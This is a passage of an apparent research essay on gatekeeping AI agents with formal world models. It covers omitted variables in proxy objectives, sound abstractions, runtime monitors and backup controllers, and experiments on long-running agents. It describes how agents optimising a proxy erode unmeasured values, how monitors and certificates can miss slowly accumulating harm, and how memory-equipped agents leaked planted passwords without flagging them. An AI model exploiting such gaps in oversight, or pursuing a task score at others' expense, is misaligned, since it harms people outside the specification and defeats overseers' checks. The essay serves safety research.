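They do apply to an agent that maximises a task score if using up the omitted variable raises that score and the gatekeeper allows the trade. The gatekeeper does not check the omitted variable, and it will not block a rise in a mentioned attribute if the specification sets only a minimum for that attribute. Suppose a gatekeeper for the content feed requires revenue and engagement to stay at 1 or above. Every state in the table passes, and the agent ends up where it would have without a gatekeeper. An upper limit of 10 on the proxy would have stopped the agent at the best point, but choosing that number would have required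 knowing about diversity and well-being.

Real agents may not maximise one fixed score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how developers train general-purpose models in several stages with different objectives, which leaves the models with a mix of partly conflicting aims. The theorems fit best when a company adds a single measure of success to those aims, as the hospital does with its cost target.

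### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues address this worry by ruling out specifications that reward ever more of something and requiring that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once a plan satisfies the specification, the agent gains nothing under it by going further. Dalrymple's post *A list of core AI safety problems* adds that the score should stop rising at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%. Otherwise, in an uncertain world, an agent could always gain a little more certainty by acquiring more power.

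On the content feed, the reply works if the target is modest. An agent that needs a proxy value of 10, and trims diversity and well-being only as far as necessary, stops at (5, 5, 5, 5) with a utility of 20. With a target of 14, the best it can do is (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is back at 16. The state (5, 5, 0, 0) also meets the target of 10 within the resource limit, but its utility is only 10, lower than that of any state in the table. An agent may have no reason to preserve diversity even when it has no reason to sacrifice it. Dalrymple's post acknowledges a similar difficulty, that the easiest plan to find may involve unacceptable control over irrelevant variables, and proposes a penalty for departing from the status quo.

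The hospital's shelves are full enough and its spending is within budget, as specified, but the agent still earns $10 for each crate it replaces. To remove that incentive, the hospital would have to cap the agent's own score as well. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops agents of this kind, which aim to bring expected totals into a target range and use safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so.

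Even a capped agent can favour plans that draw on the omitted variable. In the hospital's model, a rush order makes an empty shelf less likely and uses up only money. If the agent searches for any plan that reaches 98%, plans that rely heavily on rush orders will pass more easily than they should.

An agent can also optimise less by picking at random from the actions that are good enough, which researchers call quantilization. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random draw is very likely safe, whereas a thorough search might find the rotten one. This protects against rare, extreme actions. But if ordinary rush orders each use up a little goodwill, an agent that picks ordinary actions at random will still use it up at the ordinary rate. Limiting how strongly an agent optimises would also probably reduce its performance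 too much to be a worthwhile safeguard, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

### Two remedies and what they require

The first remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy equals true utility with those values fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. On the content feed, this is safe but achieves nothing. Keeping diversity and well-being both at 7 uses a total of 98 of the 100 units of resource, and revenue and engagement already make the best use of the remaining 2. The remedy helps only where there is spare resource or where trading one mentioned attribute for another would raise utility. It also requires the agent to leave unchanged what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

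The second remedy is to update the objective at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because between two reviews an agent could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as doing so improves the proxy. If the objective then names the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small step that improves the proxy also improves true utility (Theorem 3). On the feed, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities until all four attributes reach 5. A designer who reviewed the objective often enough could stop the agent near that point, where utility is close to its maximum of 20.

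Combining the remedies does better in theory. In each period, the objective includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed. It might first trade diversity for revenue, moving from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trade well-being for engagement, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5). Utility rises from 16 to 18 and then to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best feasible state. They assume diminishing returns, a convex constraint, and an agent that moves slowly compared with the reviews and does not obstruct changes to its objective.

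The person who updates the objective must also be able to rank all L attributes, including those the objective leaves out. A manager who knows about goodwill but cannot put a number on it could plausibly do this, since she can phone the dispatcher before each review. A manager who has never thought of goodwill would renew the objective unchanged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also has no recovery rate, so the agent can restore diversity as quickly as it cut it. Lost goodwill returns more slowly. If 2% of the remaining loss were recovered each day, about half of the loss would remain five weeks after a review led the hospital to stop all rush orders.

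## The argument over conservative world models

The hospital's world model included a rule that rush orders always arrive the next day, which stopped being true with the strict supplier on day 80. A more cautious model would specify only what is certain, perhaps that a rush order arrives within fifteen days, and leave the rest open. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI base much of their argument on such models, but critics doubt that anyone can build one that is both true and useful.

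### Sound models that leave things open

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who now directs ARIA's programme, has defended the approach at length. Ammann grants that every model is imperfect. A guarantee requires the model to be sound, which means that everything it implies about the real system is true. The model need not be complete, which would mean that every truth about the system follows from it. For example, a model can imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without implying what the temperature will be. That bound is enough if the specification forbids only temperatures above 60.

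A model can leave a quantity open through nondeterminism, which here means listing the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The verifier must then check the specification against every behaviour on the list. Imprecise probability is a middle course, in which the model gives a set of probability distributions instead of one. A hospital's model might put the chance of a late delivery anywhere between 1% and 30%, and a plan would pass only if the shelves stayed full enough at 30%.

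The paper defines a sound abstraction formally. Let X be the set of real states and ΔX the probability distributions over them, so that the real dynamics are a function f: X → ΔX. The model has its own set of states A and its own dynamics g: A → ΔA. A relation a: X → 𝒫A links each real state to the model states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction if

f ; a ≼ a ; g

The semicolon means "and then". On the left, the world takes a step and someone describes the result in the model's terms. On the right, someone describes the present state in the same terms and the model takes the step. The symbol ≼ means the right side allows for everything the left side can produce.

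If we ignore the probabilities, the condition is that whenever a real state x can lead to a state x′, the model must allow a step from the description of x to the description of x′. If this holds for every step, it holds for any sequence of steps, so the real system can never break a limit that the model can never break.

The condition covers every real state, including those the hospital has not yet reached. Two mornings can have the same shelves, accounts and delivery times but different amounts of lost goodwill, such as 10 units and 59.9. A model that omits goodwill represents both mornings as the same state. On the second morning, one more rush order makes the supplier slow down, so a sound model has to allow for slow deliveries from that state. It must therefore allow for them on day 1 as well, when the supplier has no grievance.

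Ammann's example of a successful abstraction is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but a version with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody certified how wrong the spring model could be, so the robot shows that a crude model can work but doesn't prove that such a model is sound. A badly predicted bounce is also noticeable within a second, while lost goodwill can take months to notice.

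### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to turn into symbols. Even with such rules, nobody could collect enough data about the starting state. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their proof covered only the program's internal workings. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not address the other four-fifths. Dickson thinks predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating some 36 trillion cells over several years, whereas in 2022 a leading group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

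Ammann replies that safety does not require such precision. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, biologists could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Because this test is an overapproximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that this is too hard for now.

The reply addresses the demand for a full simulation but covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool, and a sequence can code for a toxin without being part of a virus. A model of how viruses enter cells could be sound and still omit both. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, added in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown.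 A comparison against known molecules is sound only if the unknown ones do not matter.

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is more general. Even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

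Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They wrote that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Ammann adds that rival approaches don't obviously need fewer or safer assumptions.

The reply is only half convincing for goodwill. Anyone who reads the hospital's model can find the line about next-day delivery and question it. The designers also assumed that earlier rush orders don't affect deliveries, but they did so by leaving goodwill out, so there is no line to question. An explicit list of variables still helps, because an experienced buyer who reads "inventory, spending, delivery times" may ask about the supplier's patience. If a neural network ordered the gloves with no separate model, she would have no list to read. Threat modelling doesn't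 solve the problem either, because somebody still has to think of goodwill.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the AI systems people fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for those plans should be predictable enough for a good world model. This argument is somewhat persuasive about harm an AI intends. But the hospital's agent doesn't intend to harm the supplier, and it can exhaust a dispatcher's patience without being able to predict her at all.

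Ammann limits the claim to fields that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. The approach suits problems that depend on individual people's choices only where those choices average out over many people, as they do in a city's demand for electricity. Ammann also counts supply chains as a good fit, but the hospital's deliveries depend on a single dispatcher's choices, which do not average out.

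### A hidden stock that slows deliveries

Suppose the designers suspect that something outside the model could slow deliveries, but don't know what. They could add a catch-all variable, a stock that starts at zero. Each day the agent's actions add at most w to the stock, and deliveries stay normal while the stock is below a threshold Z. The designers don't know whether the stock drains, so a sound model has to allow that it never does. In the worst case, the stock reaches wt after t days. The verifier can guarantee normal deliveries only while wt is less than Z, so the guarantee lapses after Z/w days. From then on, the model allows slow deliveries on any day.

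Here is how this would work with the strict supplier if the designers happened to choose the correct threshold, 60, and the correct cost, half a unit per rush order.

| Rush orders per day | Worst-case addition (w) | Day the guarantee lapses (Z/w) | Day deliveries really slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60 | never |
| 3 | 1.5 | 40 | 80 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 26 |

The guarantee lapses before the harm in every row, so the extra nondeterminism works as intended. But it also stops the first hospital after 60 days, even though two rush orders a day would never have caused trouble. If designers doubled w to be safe, it would stop the hospital after 30 days.

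Once the guarantee has lapsed, pausing the rush orders does not restore it, because the worst-case stock never drains. The hospital could restore it by measuring the real stock or by establishing a minimum recovery rate. With a minimum of 2% a day, two rush orders a day never push the stock above 50, so the guarantee never lapses. But the hospital can do neither until someone identifies what the stock consists of. Until then, it can place only a fixed total number of rush orders before the guarantee lapses.

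The designers need only the ratio of w and Z, which gives the number of days within which nothing bad can happen. They might estimate it from the experience of other hospitals. But if the model omits several stocks, the one with the smallest ratio sets the limit, and the designers cannot identify that stock without knowing which ones the model omits.

### Harm that never reaches a tracked variable

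The farm scheduler is a harder case for the defence. Its model tracks crop yields, costs and the fertiliser on each field, while phosphorus builds up in the lake downstream. The phosphorus may kill the fish without affecting the crops. Extra nondeterminism would widen the range of predicted yields and costs, but the model would still predict nothing about the lake. The model could be a sound abstraction in the formal sense, because its description of each real state omits the lake and everything it implies about the fields is true.

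In the paper's formal definition, a safety specification is a function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. It can cover only what the model includes, so the farm cannot write a rule about phosphorus in the lake until someone adds the lake to the model. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. On the farm, the verifier would compare simulated futures with and without the scheduler, both of which would omit the lake.

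A specification could instead forbid "harm" in general. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept like harm is necessarily incomplete. Young turns to safety limits that physical devices enforce regardless of the software's state. A valve that capped the farm's total use of liquid fertiliser would partly protect the lake without a model of it, but someone would still need a reason to install the valve and would have to choose the cap.

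### Backup controllers and expiring certificates

Supporters would supplement the model with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and let each certificate expire unless the verifier renews it. Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but has pointed out that it would be useless to anyone who believed the guarantee. That is a little unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks the model. But a monitor can't give early warning of a stock that leaves no trace until it reaches its threshold, so a lot depends on what the backup controller can do after that.

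Ammann favours a form of backup called the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier only has to check, about two steps ahead, that the backup could still rescue the system. It does not have to prove that the main controller will always be safe.

The hospital's backup is to use only standard orders. Suppose the hospital places one every day and keeps a seven-day reserve of gloves. Each order normally takes four days to arrive, but fifteen once the supplier has put the hospital at the back of the queue. The verifier compares the seven-day reserve with the four-day delivery time and certifies that the backup is sufficient. On day 80 the supplier slows down. The monitor detects this immediately, and the backup takes over.

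If the supplier restores normal service as soon as the loss is below 60, the backup works well. The loss falls to 58.9 the next day, only one day's standard order is late, and the reserve covers the gap. But a supplier may stay resentful for longer and restore normal service only after the loss has fallen to 30. In that case, the hospital waits 35 days. The last punctual order arrives on day 83 and the next on day 95, which leaves eleven days without a delivery. The reserve covers seven of them, and the hospital has no stock for the other four.

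The verifier, which used only tracked variables, issued the same certificate in both cases. The backup protects against omitted stocks whose effects reverse quickly once the agent stops. It may fail if a stock drains slowly or not at all, or if a threshold is easier to cross than to cross back.

When a certificate expires and the verifier cannot renew it, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the system shut down or move to a safe mode. Since a stock carries over from one period to the next, each new certificate has to start from the catch-all variable's previous total. At three rush orders a day, a first certificate of 30 days would use 45 of the 60 units, and the second would use the remaining 15 by its tenth day. If the hospital reset the variable to zero at each renewal, it could keep renewing forever, and the certificates would no longer guarantee that the total stayed within 60 units.

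### Proving that everything else stays the same

A related problem arises in programming, where a proof that a procedure sorts a list correctly may not show whether it also overwrites other memory. Statements about what a procedure leaves unchanged are called frame conditions, and writing them out one by one is impractical in a large program. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, makes them follow automatically.

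In this logic, {P} C {Q} means that if P describes the memory before the command C runs, then C runs without a memory fault and Q describes the memory afterwards if it finishes. The formula P ∗ R means that P and R describe two separate parts of memory. The frame rule is

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

as long as C does not assign to any program variable that R mentions. The rule works because the logic accepts {P} C {Q} only if C touches no existing memory outside the part that P describes, which is its footprint. R can therefore be any statement about the rest of memory, including parts that the person writing the proof never thought about.

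This comes close to what the hospital lacks. It would also help with the server whose jobs fail to release a little memory. If the specification requires each job to end with exactly the same memory cells allocated as when it started, a job that leaks fails its proof before it runs, so leaked memory cannot accumulate.

The rule can cover everything outside the footprint because a computer's memory is a complete list of numbered cells. That list omits wear on the disk and strain on the administrator who restarts the server. Nobody has a complete list for a hospital and its suppliers. A modeller could declare that a rush order changes only inventory, spending and delivery times, but that is false, and the verifier would have to accept it without proof.

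### Agents that expect the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds caution into the agent itself. The agent keeps a large collection of candidate models and weights each by its plausibility given the data so far. It selects the most plausible models until their combined weight passes a chosen level, then judges each plan by the selected model that predicts the least reward for it. When its prospects look poor, the agent can hand the decision to a human mentor.

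Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if its designers don't know how to specify the event. The proof relies on a candidate model having a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, then predicts no reward ever again. Past data cannot distinguish the two models, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps taking the counterpart into account. Over time, the agent also does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less often.

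Such an agent could protect the hospital without any concept of goodwill. If its human mentor had never placed more than two rush orders a day, placing three a day for a sustained period would be unprecedented, and the agent might well refuse to try it. This protection would fail if earlier buyers had regularly used up suppliers' goodwill, because the agent would then have a precedent for doing the same.

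The guarantee and the bound of Bengio and colleagues both assume that the true model is among the candidates. Cohen and Hutter can make that plausible by including an enormous range of models, but then no real computer could run the agent. The right amount of pessimism is also hard to set, because every day is new in some respect and an agent that treated every novelty as a possible disaster would leave all the work to its mentor.

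### ARIA's change of course

ARIA began its programme in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was also meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In November 2025 the agency abandoned its plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, and that general models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

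ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. According to the programme page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

The May 2026 thesis describes the programme's new direction. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools (languages, databases and proof checkers) that people and AI agents can use to write and check formal models. Because agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely, the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

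ARIA attributes this change to the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for international agreement. It does not report that its world models failed, so the change need not be a concession to the critics. *Funded projects* still lists finding ways to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains" as a goal for ARIA's theory teams, and in its thesis, ARIA expects to reach energy, transport and supply chains as the tools mature. But the change delays the most informative test for this dispute, which is whether anyone can write a sound and useful model of something like a hospital's suppliers.

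### Whether software leaves less out

In its £20 million call for proposals of May 2026, ARIA argues that software is a more favourable domain. The call covers "pure cyber" attacks, in which an attacker only sends bits through wires, and describes the surface open to them as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". If designers can specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has no unspecified behaviour to exploit. Some practical support comes from HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a crew.

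Proofs about software are also getting easier to produce. Verifying 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years. In a recent benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But easier verification doesn't show that the specifications, or the world models behind them, cover enough.

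The call's definition of pure cyber explicitly excludes misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers, physical side channels and attackers who trick people. According to the call, pure cyber attacks account for an estimated 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so most of the damage involves something outside the definition. There are also gaps below the level of the program. Correct source code can compile to vulnerable machine code, manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose, and hardware can break the assumptions of a software model.

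One of the call's example projects, a verified controller for a private network, shows where the boundary falls. The controller decides which devices can reach which others. The proof must show that only authorised devices have access and that this stays true each time someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws a permission. Leftover permissions could easily build up over the years, but the model contains every permission, so the proof rules this out. However, the project treats the issuing of identities as a trusted input. If an employer is slow to report that people have left, former employees' access will accumulate even though every change to the network passes its check.

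Software seems to have fewer omitted variables than a supply chain, at least inside the machine, where designers can list the whole state and prove frame conditions about it. ARIA warns that a specification may still be incomplete and that a threat model may miss real routes of attack, so it plans to pay an independent red team £2–3 million to look for such gaps. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for the red team to attack it and one to review the results. A week should be long enough to exploit many kinds of forgotten assumption, but it is too short to observe a fault that takes 80 days to fill a server's memory. The red team might still find that fault by reading the code, which it can do throughout the first six weeks.

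## Experiments with AI agents over long runs

In a long-run test for slow accumulation, each step should look acceptable to whoever checks it, something should carry over from one step to the next, and the experimenter needs a comparison in which nothing carries over. Without that comparison, the experimenter can't tell whether an agent got worse because of accumulation or because the tasks got harder. The studies with the most detailed results each meet some of these conditions. None of them uses a formal verifier with a world model to check the agent's actions, so a passed test or a verdict of "safe" has to substitute for the verifier's approval.

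Steps that are each acceptable can also be unsafe together without any slow build-up. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Two actions are enough for a leak, and runs in the paper's experiments typically lasted 2 to 25 steps. An agent that works for months and remembers what it did is closer to the hospital's situation than these short runs are.

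### Memory that fills up

Many agents store notes on past work and look them up later. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such an agent becomes less safe as harmless notes accumulate, with no attacker involved. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a diabetic patient, which is reasonable at the time. Months later, it retrieves them to answer another patient and reveals the first patient's details.

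The researchers first ran an email assistant on the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. As the assistant handled 1,867 emails in order, the total number of unsafe replies climbed. The total also climbed for an assistant with no memory. The emails became more numerous and more sensitive because Enron was approaching collapse, and a running total can't fall in any case. The assistants with memory had higher totals, but the rise alone didn't show what effect memory had.

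To separate the two causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions, froze the memory and asked 40 test questions without letting the agent store anything from them. Then they reset the agent, replayed the first 400 interactions and asked the same 40 questions, and so on. The same model also answered each question with no memory at all. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. If U(x, ℓ) is 1 when question x produces such a violation after ℓ interactions and 0 otherwise, the measured rate is

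q(ℓ) = (1/40) Σ U(x, ℓ)

The team applied this to eight memory designs. The tasks came from a synthetic medical practice and a synthetic university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each, and from Enron email. For most designs, q rose with ℓ. Designs that searched the whole history by meaning reached a q of 0.3 to 0.5 on the synthetic tasks, while a short-term memory that favoured recent items stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. On Enron the rates were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but followed the same pattern.

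The stock equation predicts a difference of this kind. A memory that keeps everything has a recovery rate of zero, while one that soon drops old items has a high rate, so its contents level off. The comparison is loose because the designs also differ in other ways, such as whether they summarise. A summary can merge harmless facts into a harmful one. In one case, an assistant stored two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 as a range, then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

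Fixed questions do not control for the order of the emails. If later emails are more sensitive, a larger memory also contains more sensitive material. The researchers therefore shuffled the interactions before replaying them, which mixed early and late emails at every memory size. The upward trend remained in several designs, although it weakened a lot in one that stores memories in a tree.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, judged the replies, and a human checked 855 pairs of them. The model marked 161 of these pairs as memory-induced violations, and the human confirmed 81. On the registrar tasks, the human confirmed only 29% of the marked pairs. The true rates could therefore be half the reported ones or less. The model wrongly flagged about 17% of the safe replies written with memory but only 5% of those written without it, and errors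 that depend on having a memory might also grow with its size. This casts doubt on Al-Tawaha and colleagues' argument that the errors raise the rates equally at every memory size and so can't create a trend. One of the two sets of test questions also contained only questions that some design had already failed in a trial. A random set gave lower rates but the same trend.

A second experiment measured violations without the judge. The researchers planted unique strings as passwords on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, where an agent works inside a user's computer. A violation meant that a planted string appeared in the agent's reply, files or logs. In each of 20 tasks, the agent followed a workflow note that it had written itself, and only the amount of unrelated, routine material in memory varied, from none to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words). The violation rate rose with that amount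 in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw and reached 0.30 on SecLaw. The counts are small (0.30 of 20 tasks is six), but because the rise was consistent and the measure exact, this is the study's best evidence that accumulation itself does harm. No agent pointed out that it was exposing a password.

Accumulated memory makes the agent more likely to propose an action that is unsafe on its own, such as a reply that contains a password, and a check on the reply could stop it. By contrast, the hospital's last rush order before the delay is no worse than its first. The agent's memory is also easy to inspect, whereas the hospital has no record of its supplier's goodwill. The researchers built a monitor that reads what the agent has retrieved before it replies. The monitor caught 97% of violations on the medical tasks and 98% on the registrar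 tasks, but it also raised many false alarms.

### Code that an agent keeps extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how shortcuts in a coding agent's early code affect its later work. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous one, but no record of the earlier conversation. For example, a code-search tool must first handle only Python, then add JavaScript and C++, then search by code structure, and later support three more languages. The specifications describe only what the program must do, and the agent never sees the tests, so it has to choose its own design and build on it at later checkpoints.

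The researchers tracked two features of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. Each function gets a mass,

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

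and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. A program whose logic is spread over many small functions has an erosion near 0, and one that keeps nearly everything in a single tangled function has an erosion near 1.

Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function that grew from 38 lines with a cyclomatic complexity of 13 to 240 lines with a complexity of 92 by the eighth checkpoint. The agent had repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing a shared helper.

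| Average across runs | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, core tests | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Pass rate, detailed functionality tests | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Pass rate, error-handling tests | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Functions with a CC of at least 10 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| CC of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |

The detailed functionality tests come closest to showing steps that look fine while hidden problems accumulate. Their pass rate fell by only five points while the number of complex functions rose more than sixfold. But the other tests did show a decline, and the agents failed too often for each step to count as acceptable. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem. Newer models may do much better, which would make the benchmark a clearer test of accumulation.

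The design also makes it hard to tell whether old code caused the later failures, because later checkpoints may be harder. A control could give some agents a clean reference solution before each new checkpoint and compare them with agents that must build on their own code. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately excluded reference solutions, because replacing an agent's code would remove the effect of its early decisions on later problems. Including them in a second arm of the experiment would have measured the size of that effect.

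The benchmark's sensitivity analysis suggests that erosion matters little for correctness. Erosion had practically no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from start to end, but a larger program would cost more to extend even without erosion. Erosion clearly accumulates, but the benchmark does not establish that it is a stock with a harmful threshold.

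Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects measured for comparison. It rose over time in 53% of the open-source projects. Agents added 0.0264 to erosion per checkpoint, while the median increase between sampled commits in the open-source projects was 0.0053. These rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, and many of the open-source projects were already mature. Field data would be needed to tell whether AI-written code decays faster in companies that maintain it for years.

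Orlanski and colleagues also tried prompting the agents to avoid a list of bad coding habits. The prompt cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it fully passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code still deteriorated at about the same rate. In the stock equation, the prompt lowered the starting level z(0) but left the addition δ almost unchanged, which delays the crossing of a threshold but does not prevent it. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to end under this prompt.

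### World models with part of the screen hidden

In the first two studies, something builds up but there is no world model. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) did roughly the opposite, studying two systems that learn a world model from a game's screen, DreamerV3 and STORM. They hid parts of the screen during both training and testing, but the hidden variables still affected the game. Each system trained for 100,000 steps in three separate runs on each version of four Atari games.

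| Game and hidden variable | DreamerV3, normal → hidden | STORM, normal → hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, the ball outside one narrow window | 60.7 → 10.7 | 24.2 → 12.1 |
| Breakout, everything outside a random circle | 60.7 → 1.9 | 24.2 → 4.0 |
| Boxing, scores and clock | 84.2 → 86.9 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
| Boxing, the opponent 70% of the time | 84.2 → 56.5 | 86.2 → 52.7 |
| Gopher, tunnels and the gopher underground | 3,235 → 1,521 | 3,812 → 936 |
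| BankHeist, city blocks in 75% of frames | 562 → 850 | 1,016 → 43 |

Hiding the ball in Breakout was disastrous, while hiding the score and clock in Boxing did no harm. This fits Dalrymple and colleagues' view that a world model only needs to be complete enough for its purpose. An engineer could have guessed that the ball mattered and the clock didn't. The experiments didn't test whether either system could work out what was missing.

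The BankHeist result shows that a good score can conceal a poor model. DreamerV3 scored higher with the city blocks hidden, though its scores varied so much between runs that the gain may be chance. It waited near the city gates and moved from one city to the next to rob nearby banks, an unusual tactic that rarely required knowing the layout. STORM explored inside the cities and scored almost nothing. Wang and colleagues warn that models of DreamerV3's type, which compress what they observe into a compact internal state, may lose information about hazards in ways that are hard to audit.

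Barsainyan and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the next frame of BankHeist from a clear or an obscured starting view. They concluded that DreamerV3 was the more brittle of the two because its prediction error was 1.15 higher on average after an obscured start. This conclusion is weak because the average covers six cases with a standard deviation of 2.46, and one case accounts for nearly all of it. A more worrying result for anyone who would use a learned model as a gatekeeper came when they added rare random jumps between cities. The variance of actual outcomes rose by about 300, but the variance that the models predicted rose by about 0.01, so a gatekeeper that relied on the models' own uncertainty would have had almost no warning.

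STORI tests omitted variables, but their effects don't accumulate slowly. A system that can't see the ball loses points within seconds and can adapt during training. The ball's last visible position also helps predict where it will reappear. With the strict supplier, the hospital's agent gets no such feedback before day 80.

### Side effects and long tasks, as judged by AI

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which has the largest set of recent figures on side effects, tested 12 language models as agents in 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios. It defines "negative side effects" as pursuing the stated task while neglecting harm to the environment, resources, other people or safety limits. It defines "long-horizon instability" as small errors, gaps in memory or inconsistent decisions compounding into a larger failure as steps accumulate. The judge rated 61.9% of the side-effect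 episodes and 71.5% of the instability episodes unsafe.

These percentages describe how often agents failed in scenarios that the researchers had designed to provoke each kind of failure, while a simulated user pressed the agent to cut corners. GPT-5.4 expanded most of the scenarios from human examples, built the simulated tools, played the user and judged the results. With Llama-4-Maverick as the judge, the rates for the same two categories were 65.1% and 81.3%. Four people also labelled 160 episodes from all categories, with two people labelling each episode. The pairs agreed on 80% of episodes, and individual labels matched GPT-5.4's in 78.1% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but borderline cases could shift the figures noticeably.

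The main test also allowed at most four turns, which is very short for a study of long-horizon behavior. In the only part of the study that isolates the length of the run, Jia and colleagues ran 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns, using five models. With the longer limit, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. In the 35 scenarios on long-horizon instability, it rose from 62.9% (22 scenarios) to 80.0% (28 scenarios).

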